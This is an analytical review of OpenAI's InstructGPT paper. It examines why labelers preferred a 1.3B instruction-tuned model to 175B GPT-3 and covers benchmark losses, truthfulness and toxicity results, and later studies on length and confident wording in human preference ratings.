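OpenAI's comparison used prompts as customers had typed them, with at most one general-purpose text added. A business building a product on GPT-3 might instead spend weeks refining a prompt for its task, testing many versions before choosing one. The comparison is therefore good evidence of what a customer would get from a typical request, but weaker evidence about a carefully built application, where GPT-3 would have been closer to its best.

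### Judging requests that other people wrote

OpenAI defined alignment as doing what the user intends, but the labelers were not the users. They had to guess from the prompt what its writer wanted, without knowing how the writer planned to use the answer. Ouyang and colleagues note that these guesses could differ from what the users intended.

The user's intent was often easy to guess, as in a request for ten science fiction books to read next. But labelers marked the intent as unclear for 7.9% of the test prompts. One of the paper's illustrative prompts is just "start with where", and another repeats the sentence "I like to play Call of Duty" four times. A base model would probably respond to the second by writing the sentence a fifth time, and it is hard to say whether that is wrong. OpenAI told labelers to skip a prompt when the task was very unclear.

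OpenAI could have avoided the problem by asking customers to rate answers to their own prompts. Instead, its ratings came from informed strangers, whose opinion of an answer is probably a good substitute for the user's on simple requests but a worse one on specialized work.

### The labelers' instructions

For the final evaluation, OpenAI reversed the priorities it had set during training and told labelers that, for most tasks, being truthful and harmless mattered more than being helpful. But labelers were to rate an answer higher if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine, law or a loan application.

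Putting truthfulness and harmlessness first in the evaluation probably made the test harder for InstructGPT, because its reward model had learned from rankings that put helpfulness first. OpenAI said it made the change because truthfulness and harmlessness were what it really cared about. It kept helpfulness first in training because changing that would have required teaching the model when to refuse a request, which it left for later work.

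Another part of the instructions favoured InstructGPT. For borderline cases, OpenAI told labelers to consider which output they would "rather receive from a customer assistant" who was trying to help with the task. The instructions also listed examples of helpful behaviour, including using clear language, answering the question the user meant to ask, and not rambling. OpenAI had trained InstructGPT, but not GPT-3, on answers from people following similar guidance.

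Labelers compared the two models as assistants and preferred the 1.3B model's outputs. That was a reasonable comparison, since customers were paying for help with tasks, but it did not test which model knew more or could solve harder problems.

### Whether the models had learned one team's tastes

Since the same contractors provided the training data and judged the results, InstructGPT might have learned only what these 40 people liked. OpenAI tested this by hiring a second group of labelers who had produced none of the training data. They came from the same two companies, but OpenAI did not screen them.

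These held-out labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original team. They also agreed with one another slightly more often (77.3% of the time, against 72.6% for the training labelers), so agreement did not depend on the screening. Reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose data they had not been trained on almost as well as those of labelers whose data they had, which also suggests that the preferences were not specific to the original team.

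Labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they chose at random between two answers. If every pair had a better answer and each labeler independently picked it with the same probability, that probability would have to be about 84% to produce this much agreement. This is only a rough guide because some pairs are much closer than others, but it suggests that labelers saw real differences between answers and also made many choices that another careful person would have made differently.

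The results from held-out labelers rule out the narrowest version of the objection. They do not show that a wider public would make the same choices, because OpenAI recruited these freelancers from the same sources for the same kind of work. Ouyang and colleagues called the experiment preliminary and wrote that the models were aligned to the preferences of their labelers and researchers. The researchers had considerable influence because they wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room.

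### Preferred answers could still be bad

A ranking can show that one answer is better than others without showing that any of them is good. The paper illustrates this using only answers from 175B models. Its researchers chose the prompts to expose mistakes but did not select among the answers.

One prompt asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. GPT-3 wrote a mock-spiritual dialogue about the flavour of the awakened mind. InstructGPT answered that there was no clear answer but that some experts believed eating a sock helps the brain leave its altered state, though no hard scientific evidence supported these theories. Another prompt asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin. GPT-3 wrote that the pumpkin is a strong magnet and would pull the cannonball in. InstructGPT wrote that no one could predict the outcome accurately, then listed several possibilities,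 including that the pumpkin would break apart.

Many people would rank InstructGPT's answers higher in both cases, even though the first answer accepts a ridiculous premise and the second avoids a simple question. Ouyang and colleagues attributed the first mistake to the training data, which had few prompts with false premises. They suspected that the second came partly from telling labelers to reward answers that admit uncertainty. They also found that the model did worse when a request had several conditions, such as ten films made in the 1930s and set in France.

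### Earlier and later results with small models

Another comparison also found a smaller model with this kind of training beating a larger one without it. *I2D2* (2022) had three models from OpenAI's API write general statements about the world and measured how many were valid. Davinci, OpenAI's largest GPT-3 model, scored 53.3%, while curie-instruct, a much smaller instruction-following model, scored 60.6%. The larger instruction-following model, davinci-instruct, scored 81.9%. These were not the models in the InstructGPT paper, and the gap between davinci and curie-instruct was modest. But because the test measured whether statements were valid, a pleasant, assistant-like manner would not have been enough to win.

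OpenAI had obtained a similar result on a single task two years before InstructGPT. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They fine-tuned GPT-3-style models on summaries written by the posters themselves, collected about 65,000 human comparisons between summaries, and then used a reward model and PPO much as OpenAI later did for InstructGPT. Four of the researchers, including Ouyang, later worked on InstructGPT.

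This experiment also used a common opponent, the summary by the post's writer. Labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3B model trained on human feedback to the writers' summaries 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model about ten times as large, trained only on the example summaries, 43% of the time. These rates imply, under the Bradley-Terry formula, that the small model would win 67% of direct comparisons. The real figure may be a little lower, since the formula exaggerated the gaps between the InstructGPT models.

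In one respect this is stronger evidence than the comparison with GPT-3. The larger model had been fine-tuned on the same task, so the small model's advantage can't have come from the larger one failing to recognize that it should write a summary. The difference in size was only 10 to 1, though, instead of 135 to 1, and the models had only one task to learn.

A 6.7B model trained on feedback still did significantly better than the 1.3B one. Labelers gave the highest possible score to 45% of its summaries, compared with 23% of the writers' own summaries and 20% of those by a supervised model of the same size. The feedback-trained models also produced summaries of news articles that were almost as good as the reference ones, though they had not trained on news articles.

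In an earlier project, labelers had liked summaries that the researchers considered poor, so Stiennon and colleagues took particular care with their labelers. They wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and gave regular feedback. As a result, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another (73%). OpenAI used much the same approach for InstructGPT, which makes the data more consistent but also teaches labelers to judge as the researchers do, so high agreement is partly a result of the training.

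They also checked whether labelers were just preferring longer summaries, since the feedback-trained models had learned to write longer ones. Length explained about a third of the gap between the feedback-trained and supervised models at 6.7B. Correcting for length lowered the feedback-trained models' win rate against the writers' summaries by about 5 points, but the 6.7B model still won about 65% of the time.

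## How the 1.3B model did on benchmark tests

The labelers' comparison measured which answers people preferred. OpenAI also tested its models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions scored by a fixed method. The 1.3B InstructGPT model scored lower than the 175B GPT-3 on eight of ten language benchmarks, usually by a wide margin. On three of them, it also scored lower than the untuned 1.3B GPT-3.

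### Scores on standard language tests

Ouyang and colleagues ran each benchmark both zero-shot and few-shot. The scores below are out of 100 and come from the zero-shot runs, which are closer to how OpenAI meant customers to use InstructGPT.

| Test | Task | 1.3B GPT-3 | 1.3B InstructGPT | 175B GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Pick the most sensible of four endings to a short passage | 54.9 | 55.2 | 78.1 |
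| SQuADv2 | Answer a question from a passage, or recognize that the passage has no answer | 52.0 | 45.5 | 64.3 |
| DROP | Answer a question by counting, sorting or comparing figures in a passage | 17.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 |
| QuAC | Answer a series of linked questions about one passage | 32.1 | 35.0 | 42.6 |
| French to English | Translate a sentence | 30.7 | 25.8 | 38.9 |

Each HellaSwag question has four possible endings, and the one the model gives the highest probability counts as its answer. The score is the percentage of questions answered correctly, so guessing would score 25. The translation score, BLEU, measures how many short runs of words in the model's translation match a human translation.

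The three reading tests use F1, which compares the words in the model's answer with the words in the expected answer:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

DROP answers are scored by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, scaled to 100. Precision is the share of the model's words that appear in the expected answer, and recall is the share of the expected words that appear in the model's answer. One DROP question gives a city's population by age and asks which age group was the second largest. The expected answer is "25 to 44", and a model that writes exactly that scores 100. If it writes "People aged 25 to 44 were second", recall is still 1 but precision is 3/7, so the score falls to 60.

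Human feedback clearly improved the 1.3B model on only one of five benchmarks, QuAC. On HellaSwag, it closed only 0.3 points of the 23-point gap with the 175B GPT-3. Scores fell by 6.5 points on SQuADv2, 3 on DROP and nearly 5 on translation. The 1.3B InstructGPT also scored below the untuned 6B GPT-3 on all five tests. Adding worked examples to the prompts of the 1.3B InstructGPT and the 175B GPT-3 made little difference, and the 175B model still led by between 6 points (QuAC) and 23 points (HellaSwag).

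The small model did better on the remaining five tests. On SST, which asks whether a snippet of a film review is positive or negative, tuning raised its score from 59.2 to 81.2, while the 175B GPT-3 scored 89.8. But the untuned 1.3B model reached 84.2 when its prompt included 15 examples, so tuning mainly saved the user from having to write them. On a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, the small model improved from 59 to 72 right answers out of 104, and the 175B GPT-3 got 77. On a test of whether one statement follows from another, all three models scored within four points of each other and not far above guessing.

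Summarization was the only task on which the 1.3B InstructGPT beat the 175B GPT-3. It scored 0.214 on a measure of overlap with reference summaries, compared with 0.196 for the 175B GPT-3 and 0.182 for its own base model. OpenAI used two summarization datasets, one of news articles and one of Reddit posts, but its results table lists identical figures for both across all twelve models, so at least one row is probably a copying error.

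After training with human feedback, the 1.3B model's scores on reading and common sense mostly stayed the same or fell. This counts against the broadest form of the capability interpretation, that the training gave the model the general ability of a far larger one. If it had, its scores should have moved toward the 175B model's.

### The alignment tax

Ouyang and colleagues call this kind of loss an alignment tax, meaning that training a model to behave as people want makes it worse at something else they may care about. The tax gives people a reason to keep using the unaligned model, so the researchers expected that developers might not adopt a method with a high tax.

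The next table shows the change in zero-shot score relative to the GPT-3 model of the same size, first for plain PPO and then for PPO-ptx, the InstructGPT version, which mixes web text into its training.

| Test | 1.3B, PPO | 1.3B, PPO-ptx | 175B, PPO | 175B, PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | −4.2 | +0.3 | −3.8 | +2.6 |
| SQuADv2 | −6.6 | −6.5 | −20.6 | −4.5 |
| DROP | −3.0 | −3.0 | −14.5 | −12.3 |
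| QuAC | −3.1 | +2.9 | −8.0 | −1.0 |
| French to English | −10.8 | −4.9 | −14.8 | −4.6 |

Plain PPO lowered the scores of both the 1.3B and 175B models on all five tests. At 175B, PPO-ptx recovered more than the full loss on HellaSwag, nearly 90% of it on QuAC, almost 80% on SQuADv2 and about 70% on translation, but only 15% on DROP. The researchers wrote that PPO-ptx still lagged behind GPT-3 on DROP, SQuADv2 and translation, and that removing the remaining losses needed more work.

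At 1.3B, PPO-ptx reversed the declines on HellaSwag and QuAC and about half of the decline on translation, but none of the declines on SQuADv2 or DROP. This is a little surprising, because OpenAI had used these two tests to tune the pretraining term on a 1.3B model, and the declines went away in those experiments. The few-shot scores, measured with worked examples in the prompt, are closer to that result. The 1.3B InstructGPT was only 0.5 points below its base model on SQuADv2 and 1.5 points below on DROP.

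The 175B InstructGPT model shows the same pattern. Its DROP score was 12.3 points below GPT-3's with no examples and 1.9 points below with four. This is probably because InstructGPT learned from helpful answers that people wrote, often in full sentences, and F1 penalizes every extra word. Examples in the prompt show the model that the answer should be only a few words. If so, much of the zero-shot drop comes from the format of the answers, and the model can still read the passage about as well as before.

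Answer format can't explain the gap between the 1.3B model and the 175B GPT-3. The gap persisted when the prompt included worked examples, and it was largest on HellaSwag, where the model chooses among given endings instead of writing an answer.

### Truthfulness

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions designed to elicit popular myths, such as the idea that coughing can stop a heart attack. Its two scores are the share of answers that are true and the share that are both true and informative. A model could get a perfect score on the first by replying "I have no comment" every time, so the second is usually more revealing.

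On TruthfulQA, labelers rated the PPO models' answers better than GPT-3's by a small but statistically significant amount. The exception was the 1.3B PPO-ptx model, which they rated slightly worse than the 1.3B GPT-3. This is the same model that appears in the well-known comparison with 175B GPT-3.

The automatic scores, which came from language models trained to judge TruthfulQA answers, looked much better. By this measure, 28.5% of the 1.3B InstructGPT's answers were both true and informative, compared with 19.3% for the 1.3B GPT-3 and 25.1% for the 175B GPT-3. On truth alone, the 1.3B InstructGPT still scored slightly below the 1.3B GPT-3, at 29.7% to 31.2%. The 175B InstructGPT scored 68.9% on truth and informativeness combined, nearly three times the 175B GPT-3's score.

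In the conference version of the paper, Ouyang and colleagues thank Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of TruthfulQA's creators, for pointing out that the automatic scores overstated the PPO models' gains. The labelers' ratings are therefore better evidence than the automatic scores. The earlier version's introduction had said that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3, which the conference version changed to "more often".

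TruthfulQA's creators chose some of the questions because GPT-3 got them wrong, which could have made GPT-3 look worse than it was. On the other questions, the PPO models' lead over GPT-3 was a couple of percentage points smaller but still significant.

The pretraining term may have made the small model less truthful. The 1.3B model trained with plain PPO, without the term, gave true and informative answers 52.4% of the time on the automatic measure, and it was not an exception in the labelers' ratings. The term kept the model good at predicting web text, and plenty of web text repeats popular myths. The researchers warned that mixing in pretraining data could make undesirable behaviour more likely if the data contains it. At 1.3B, OpenAI seems to have given up some of the improvement in truthfulness to reduce the loss of performance on academic tests.

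OpenAI also tried telling the models to answer "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain. The 175B InstructGPT often did so, and by the automatic measure 32% of its answers were true but uninformative, compared with about 2% of the 1.3B InstructGPT's. The 1.3B model mostly kept answering, often wrongly, so it does not seem to have followed the instruction well.

### Toxicity and bias

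To measure toxicity, OpenAI had the models finish 5,000 sentences from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset and scored each continuation with Perspective API, an automatic service that rates how offensive text is. OpenAI tested the models with no instruction, with an instruction to be polite, respectful and unbiased, and with an instruction to be as biased and offensive as possible. The average scores are below, and lower scores mean less toxic text.

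| Instruction | 1.3B GPT-3 | 1.3B InstructGPT | 175B GPT-3 | 175B InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.228 | 0.228 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.211 | 0.179 | 0.233 | 0.196 |
| Be offensive | 0.250 | 0.263 | 0.285 | 0.400 |

Human feedback made no difference to toxicity when the prompt included no instruction. The InstructGPT models were less toxic than GPT-3 only when the prompt included an instruction to be respectful, and they were more toxic when it included an instruction to be offensive. With the offensive prompt, the 6B InstructGPT had a toxicity score of 0.512, about twice that of the 6B GPT-3.

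Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rate continuations of 1,729 prompts by three 175B models: GPT-3, SFT and InstructGPT. The labelers found InstructGPT less toxic than GPT-3 when the models were instructed to be respectful, and about equally toxic without that instruction. The SFT model was the least toxic, but its continuations fit the prompts worst and labelers ranked them last. The researchers suspected that it wrote very short or degenerate text.

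These results are consistent with the model having learned to follow the instructions in its prompt. Ouyang and colleagues thought their models' greatest limitation might be that they usually follow instructions even when this could cause harm. But their definition of alignment also covered unstated intentions, such as not being toxic, and the toxicity results show little progress on those.

For bias, OpenAI used pairs of sentences that differ only in which group a person belongs to. One pair has a mechanic telling a customer that "he" or "she" had finished the repair. The score is the entropy of the model's choice between the two versions:

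$$H = -\sum_i P_i \log_2 P_i$$

*P* is the probability the model gives each version, scaled so the two add up to 1. A model with no preference gives each version 50% and scores 1, which counts as unbiased. A 90–10 split scores 0.47. On Winogender, the set with the mechanic, the 1.3B InstructGPT scored 0.760 and its base model 0.750. On CrowS-Pairs, a larger set that covers more kinds of stereotype, both scored 0.448. Telling the 1.3B InstructGPT to be respectful lowered its scores to 0.608 and 0.310, which by this measure means more bias.

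The researchers noticed a weakness in using entropy to measure bias. Entropy falls whenever a model becomes more certain, whether it prefers the stereotyped sentence or the other one, and instructions seemed to make the InstructGPT models more certain in general. The results are good evidence that human feedback did not reduce bias, but poor evidence that the respectful instruction increased it.

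### FLAN, T0 and what customers asked for

Ouyang and colleagues argued that academic datasets poorly reflect how customers use language models. Their main evidence was that the 175B InstructGPT far outperformed the GPT-3 models that OpenAI had fine-tuned on FLAN and T0.

To make the academic datasets T0 and FLAN comparable in size, OpenAI cut T0 from 96 million examples to about a million; FLAN has 1.2 million. OpenAI tried different learning rates and kept the version of each model that scored highest with the reward model. The FLAN model's reward stopped improving after about 400,000 examples, so more training would probably not have helped.

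Labelers rated the FLAN and T0 models only about level with few-shot GPT-3, although each had trained on about 900,000 examples. They preferred the 175B SFT model, which had trained on fewer than 13,000 prompts with example answers. The choice of examples affected these labelers' ratings far more than the number of examples did.

The researchers gave two explanations. First, academic datasets favour tasks that a computer can score, such as classification and question answering. Those two made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Second, it is hard to build academic datasets with as wide a variety of requests as real users make.

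The five tests in the first table represent customers' use of the API even less well than the 18% suggests. SQuADv2, DROP and QuAC ask questions about a supplied passage, a task that made up 2.6% of customers' prompts. OpenAI counted translation as rewriting, which made up 6.6%. Customers would not normally pay for a model to choose the right ending for a passage. A model could do much worse than another on all five tests and still be better for most of what customers used the API for.

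The FLAN and T0 experiment showed that training on academic tasks does not produce an assistant that labelers like. It did not test whether benchmarks measure something that customers need. A customer who wants a contract summarized or a question answered from a manual needs a model that reads accurately, and the benchmark scores suggest that the 1.3B InstructGPT read less accurately than the 175B GPT-3.

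The labelers' comparison probably also had too few of the specialized requests on which a larger model's knowledge would be useful, because OpenAI generally told labelers to skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked. Even on ordinary requests, a labeler may not notice that one of two plausible answers has a wrong date. The academic tests include too little writing. Ouyang and colleagues thought that the most broadly capable instruction-following model would train on both kinds of data.

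### Tests by outside researchers

In November 2022, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University published a much broader set of tests, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*. They ran 30 models on 16 core tasks, including answering questions, summarizing news, ranking search results and detecting toxic comments. They gave every model the same prompts, usually with five worked examples to show base models what kind of answer to give.

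Three of the models are relevant to the 1.3B result. Davinci was OpenAI's 175B GPT-3, and babbage was the untuned 1.3B version. Text-babbage-001 was an instruction-following model that OpenAI sold to customers. It was related to the 1.3B model in the InstructGPT paper, but OpenAI trained it without PPO. Liang and colleagues list its size as unknown, while *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) lists the InstructGPT version of babbage at about 1.3 billion parameters.

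Liang and colleagues compared models by win rate, but here a win means scoring higher than another model on the same task. They ranked 28 models by how often they won on accuracy, leaving out two that OpenAI had built for writing code. OpenAI's other models in the ranking show how instruction training affected accuracy at different sizes:

| Base model | Its rank | Instruction-following model | Its rank |
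|---|---|---|---|
| ada (350M) | 26 | text-ada-001 | 27 |
| babbage (1.3B) | 25 | text-babbage-001 | 20 |
| curie (6.7B) | 17 | text-curie-001 | 15 |
| davinci (175B) | 7 | text-davinci-002 | 1 |

Text-babbage-001 was clearly more accurate than babbage, and it beat some much larger models, including a 100-billion-parameter model trained largely on Russian text. But davinci and several untuned models of 6 to 7 billion parameters were well ahead of it. Text-davinci-002 ranked first, but that result is harder to interpret because it was a later model and may have differed from davinci in more than its instruction training.

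Only the ten most accurate models won 55% or more of their comparisons. Liang and colleagues report that all ten had more than 50 billion parameters, but they list the size of one, text-davinci-002, as unknown, so the finding strictly covers only the other nine. Davinci was in this group, while text-babbage-001 ranked just below a model that won less than 25% of its comparisons.

The researchers added that their prompts probably suited small models poorly, and that fine-tuning a small model for each task might work better. Prompt format can change scores a lot. OPT, a 175B model from Meta, got 79.1% on HellaSwag when the researchers scored each ending separately, and 30.2% when they listed the endings together as in a multiple-choice exam. A gap of a few points between two models on such a test means little, but the gap between text-babbage-001 and davinci was measured across 16 tasks.

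At OpenAI's prices, the whole set of tests cost the Stanford team $8,440 with davinci and $210 with text-babbage-001, for about the same amount of text. For a simple task that both models could do, a customer would have had a good reason to choose the smaller one.

Liang and colleagues were more positive about human feedback in large models. Anthropic's 52B model, trained with human feedback, came third on accuracy, just behind Microsoft and NVIDIA's 530B TNLG v2, an untuned model ten times its size. They concluded that instruction training and human feedback were an efficient way to improve accuracy. In *Language Models are Changing AI*, a summary of the same project, Bommasani, Liang and Lee agreed, but added that a larger model within the same family still did better and that the developers had not published how they tuned these models. The Anthropic and Microsoft models also differed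 in other ways, so human feedback may not be the only reason the smaller model did so well.

TNLG v2, the larger model, still did better on tests of factual knowledge. It got 38.5% on questions that a model had to answer from memory, compared with 28.7% for Anthropic's model, and 34.3% compared with 22.3% on a test of recalling facts about people and things. The two models did about equally well on most other tasks. Human feedback can teach a model to use what it has learned, but it contains very little of the information that a larger model picks up in pretraining.

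A narrower experiment found a much bigger gap between the small and large models. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* tested whether OpenAI's models could use written feedback to remove offensive words from a sentence. The task should have suited InstructGPT, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, but the 1.3B InstructGPT model succeeded 2.5% of the time and the untuned 175B GPT-3 38.5%. Tuning made little difference at either size, since the untuned 1.3B model scored 1.1% and the tuned 175B model 35.6%.

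## Later studies of what human preference ratings reward

OpenAI's labelers preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT model to the 175B GPT-3, even though the smaller model scored much lower on most benchmarks. A labeler may prefer an answer because it does what the prompt asked, because it is correct, or because it is longer, better laid out or more confident, and a ranking alone doesn't show which. From 2023 onward, researchers ran experiments that separate these causes. None of the studies below reran OpenAI's comparison, and most used newer base models, especially Meta's 2023 LLaMA models, so they apply to the 2022 result only by analogy.

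### Imitation models

The split between preferences and test scores appeared again when researchers tried to copy ChatGPT. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, using data that included about 50,000 conversations users had shared online. They then paid 71 crowd workers to compare the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts without knowing which was which. The workers rated about 70% of the copies' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

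The researchers also tested the models on Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions that Wikipedia can answer:

| Model | No imitation data | Trained on ChatGPT conversations | Trained on ChatGPT-written factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Training on general conversations made the copies worse at the test, though it also made them seem nearly equal to ChatGPT. Training on 6,000 questions written in the style of the test did help, which suggests that imitation can teach a narrow skill far more easily than broad knowledge.

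The copies had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. On prompts that ChatGPT answered with a list, untuned LLaMA also gave a list 13% of the time and the most heavily trained copy did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% for ChatGPT itself when it answered a second time. The share of answers that GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, judged to have an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When asked to compare two reinforcement learning methods, one copy wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its content was wrong throughout.

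Larger base models improved both the ratings and the benchmark scores, while more imitation data did little for either. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mainly helps a model express what it already knows. They wondered whether mixing ordinary pretraining text into fine-tuning would prevent the losses on benchmarks. OpenAI had already tried this with PPO-ptx, with only partial success.

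The study is good evidence that raters can overlook a large difference in knowledge. The researchers left out programming prompts because crowd workers could not judge them reliably. But both models in each of the study's comparisons answered the question, whereas GPT-3 often continued the prompt instead. Some of InstructGPT's lead must have come from attempting the task, which is a real advantage to a user. OpenAI's labelers were also screened and given detailed instructions, so they may have caught more errors than the study's crowd workers did.

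### Length

Stiennon and colleagues had found that length explained about a third of the gap between their feedback-trained and supervised summarization models. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues found a larger effect on two of three datasets. They took supervised versions of LLaMA 7B and trained them further with a reward model and PPO. The WebGPT dataset contained human preferences between answers to general questions. Stack contained technical questions from the Stack Exchange websites, with users' votes standing in for preferences. RLCD contained conversations in which a language model had written both the better and the worse reply.

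PPO increased the average answer length on all three datasets, from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. To see how much of the improvement in reward came from length, the researchers sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the reward model's scores within each band. Within these bands, 2% of the improvement remained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD, and 53% on Stack.

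They then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores what an answer says:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

Here len(*y*) is the length of answer *y*, and *L* is a target length. WebGPT's target was 156 tokens, so an answer of 156 tokens scored 1, one of 100 tokens scored 0.64 and one of 230 tokens scored 0.53. The table gives win rates against the supervised model each version started from, so 50% means no improvement.

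| Dataset | PPO with a reward model | PPO with the length formula | Longest of 8 supervised answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The formula did about as well as a model trained on preferences, but the judges were not simply rewarding length. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight supervised answers produced longer text than PPO with the formula, yet it barely helped or did slightly worse (last column). Singhal and colleagues suspected that the penalty for drifting away from the supervised model, which InstructGPT's training also used, ruled out padding and repetition, so the model could lengthen its answers only by writing more descriptively. Without the penalty, most of the gain on these two datasets disappeared.

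The judges in this experiment were language models set up to simulate human raters, and the researchers warned that these judges might themselves favour long answers. The experiment also covers only the last step of training, from a supervised model to a reinforcement learning one. In InstructGPT, that step produced the 175B model's 73.4% win rate over its supervised version. Some of that figure could be due to length, although OpenAI had told its labelers that rambling was unhelpful. The experiment is much less informative about the lead over GPT-3, because a base model's answers can fail in ways unrelated to length.

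### Confident wording and missed errors

Raters can judge an answer's tone at a glance, but they have to check whether it is true. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how much this affects ratings. They collected summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from four instruction-following models, along with reference texts. One group of crowd workers rated the overall quality of the texts, and another checked them for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most. Factual errors and misstatements of the source text lowered it much less.

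In a second experiment, the researchers added a hidden instruction telling the model to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Crowd workers again looked for errors and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also carefully checked a sample themselves. The table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

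| Instruction to the model | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 60 answers per style, so the difference between 20% and 25% could easily be chance, but the gap between the crowd workers and the researchers is too large to be chance. Assertiveness also correlated strongly with overall quality ratings (0.68, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

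Hosking and colleagues found preliminary evidence that training with human feedback makes models more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models with the same quality ratings. This part of the study is weak because the comparison model, Command 52B, differed in many other aspects of its training and came from Cohere, where two of the three researchers worked.

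These results cast some doubt on the labelers' finding that InstructGPT models made things up about half as often as GPT-3 models on tasks based on a supplied text. If InstructGPT sounded more confident, labelers may have missed more of its made-up claims. The bias could have been small, though, since OpenAI had rewarded answers that admit uncertainty. Hosking and colleagues thought that trained, well-paid raters would reduce the problem, and OpenAI's labelers fit that description better than their own raters did.

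### How little training makes an assistant

OpenAI had described its training as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) went further and proposed that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training only teaches it which format to use with users. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. To test it, they fine-tuned the 65B LLaMA on 1,000 selected examples, without rankings or reinforcement learning. They took most of the examples from Stack Exchange, the how-to site wikiHow and Reddit, and wrote 200 themselves.

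Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with five others on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer to be at least as good as that of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, 65% of the time, and at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time. The researchers wrote 230 of the test prompts, and they acknowledged that contact between the writers of the test and training prompts had led to some shared assumptions. The test may therefore have favoured LIMA.

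LIMA was also trained on more text than one might expect from 1,000 examples. Its answers averaged several hundred tokens and totaled about 685,000, slightly more than OpenAI's labelers wrote for InstructGPT.

The choice of examples mattered more than their number. When Zhou and colleagues trained a 7B model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples, its answers didn't improve, at least by ChatGPT's grading, but more varied prompts and better example answers did help. Adding just 30 example dialogues raised LIMA's share of excellent replies in conversation from 45% to 76%.

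If the hypothesis is right, it explains the 1.3B model's mixed record quite well. Training would have taught the model how to answer but left it with a small model's knowledge, and the benchmark scores are largely consistent with that. LIMA can't confirm this for small models because it was fine-tuned from a strong 65B base model.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had a tuned 7B Llama 2 model answer 1,000 prompts, then checked at every token what the untuned version would have written next. The tuned model's token was the untuned model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three choices 92.2% of the time. The tokens that changed most were words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", along with words that begin a list or a safety warning. The two models differed most near the start of an answer.

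The untuned model would not necessarily have written nearly the same answer on its own, because at each position it was continuing text that the tuned model had already begun. One different token at the start can lead a model to write another question instead of an answer, as GPT-3 did when asked to explain the moon landing. The measurement supports the view that base models contain the knowledge, but it understates how much the few tokens changed by tuning matter to a user.

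### Small tuned models against large base models

The same researchers wrote a prompt, called URIAL, to supply the missing style without fine-tuning. It contains general instructions and three example answers in a polite, well-organized format, and is 1,011 tokens long. They tested it on 1,000 prompts. GPT-4 scored most answers from 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and factual accuracy, and ChatGPT scored safety.

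Their results include a fairly close analogue of the 2022 comparison, although Lin and colleagues did not discuss it in those terms. A tuned Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters can be set against an untuned one with 70 billion:

| Llama 2 model | Average score | Factual accuracy | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, tuned with human feedback | 4.47 | 4.26 | 247 |
| 70B, untuned, simple template | 3.33 | 3.78 | 167 |
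| 70B, untuned, URIAL prompt | 4.74 | 4.65 | 171 |
| 70B, tuned with human feedback | 4.67 | 4.54 | 258 |

With only a simple template around the request, the large base model scored clearly below the small tuned one. Part of the gap came from safety, where the base model scored 1.5 and the tuned model 5.0, but the small model still led without safety, with an average of 4.36 against 3.70. The URIAL prompt then put the large model ahead. Its answers were almost the same length as before, so length can't explain the improvement. Its factual accuracy also rose, which suggests that the base model already had knowledge that the simple template didn't bring out.

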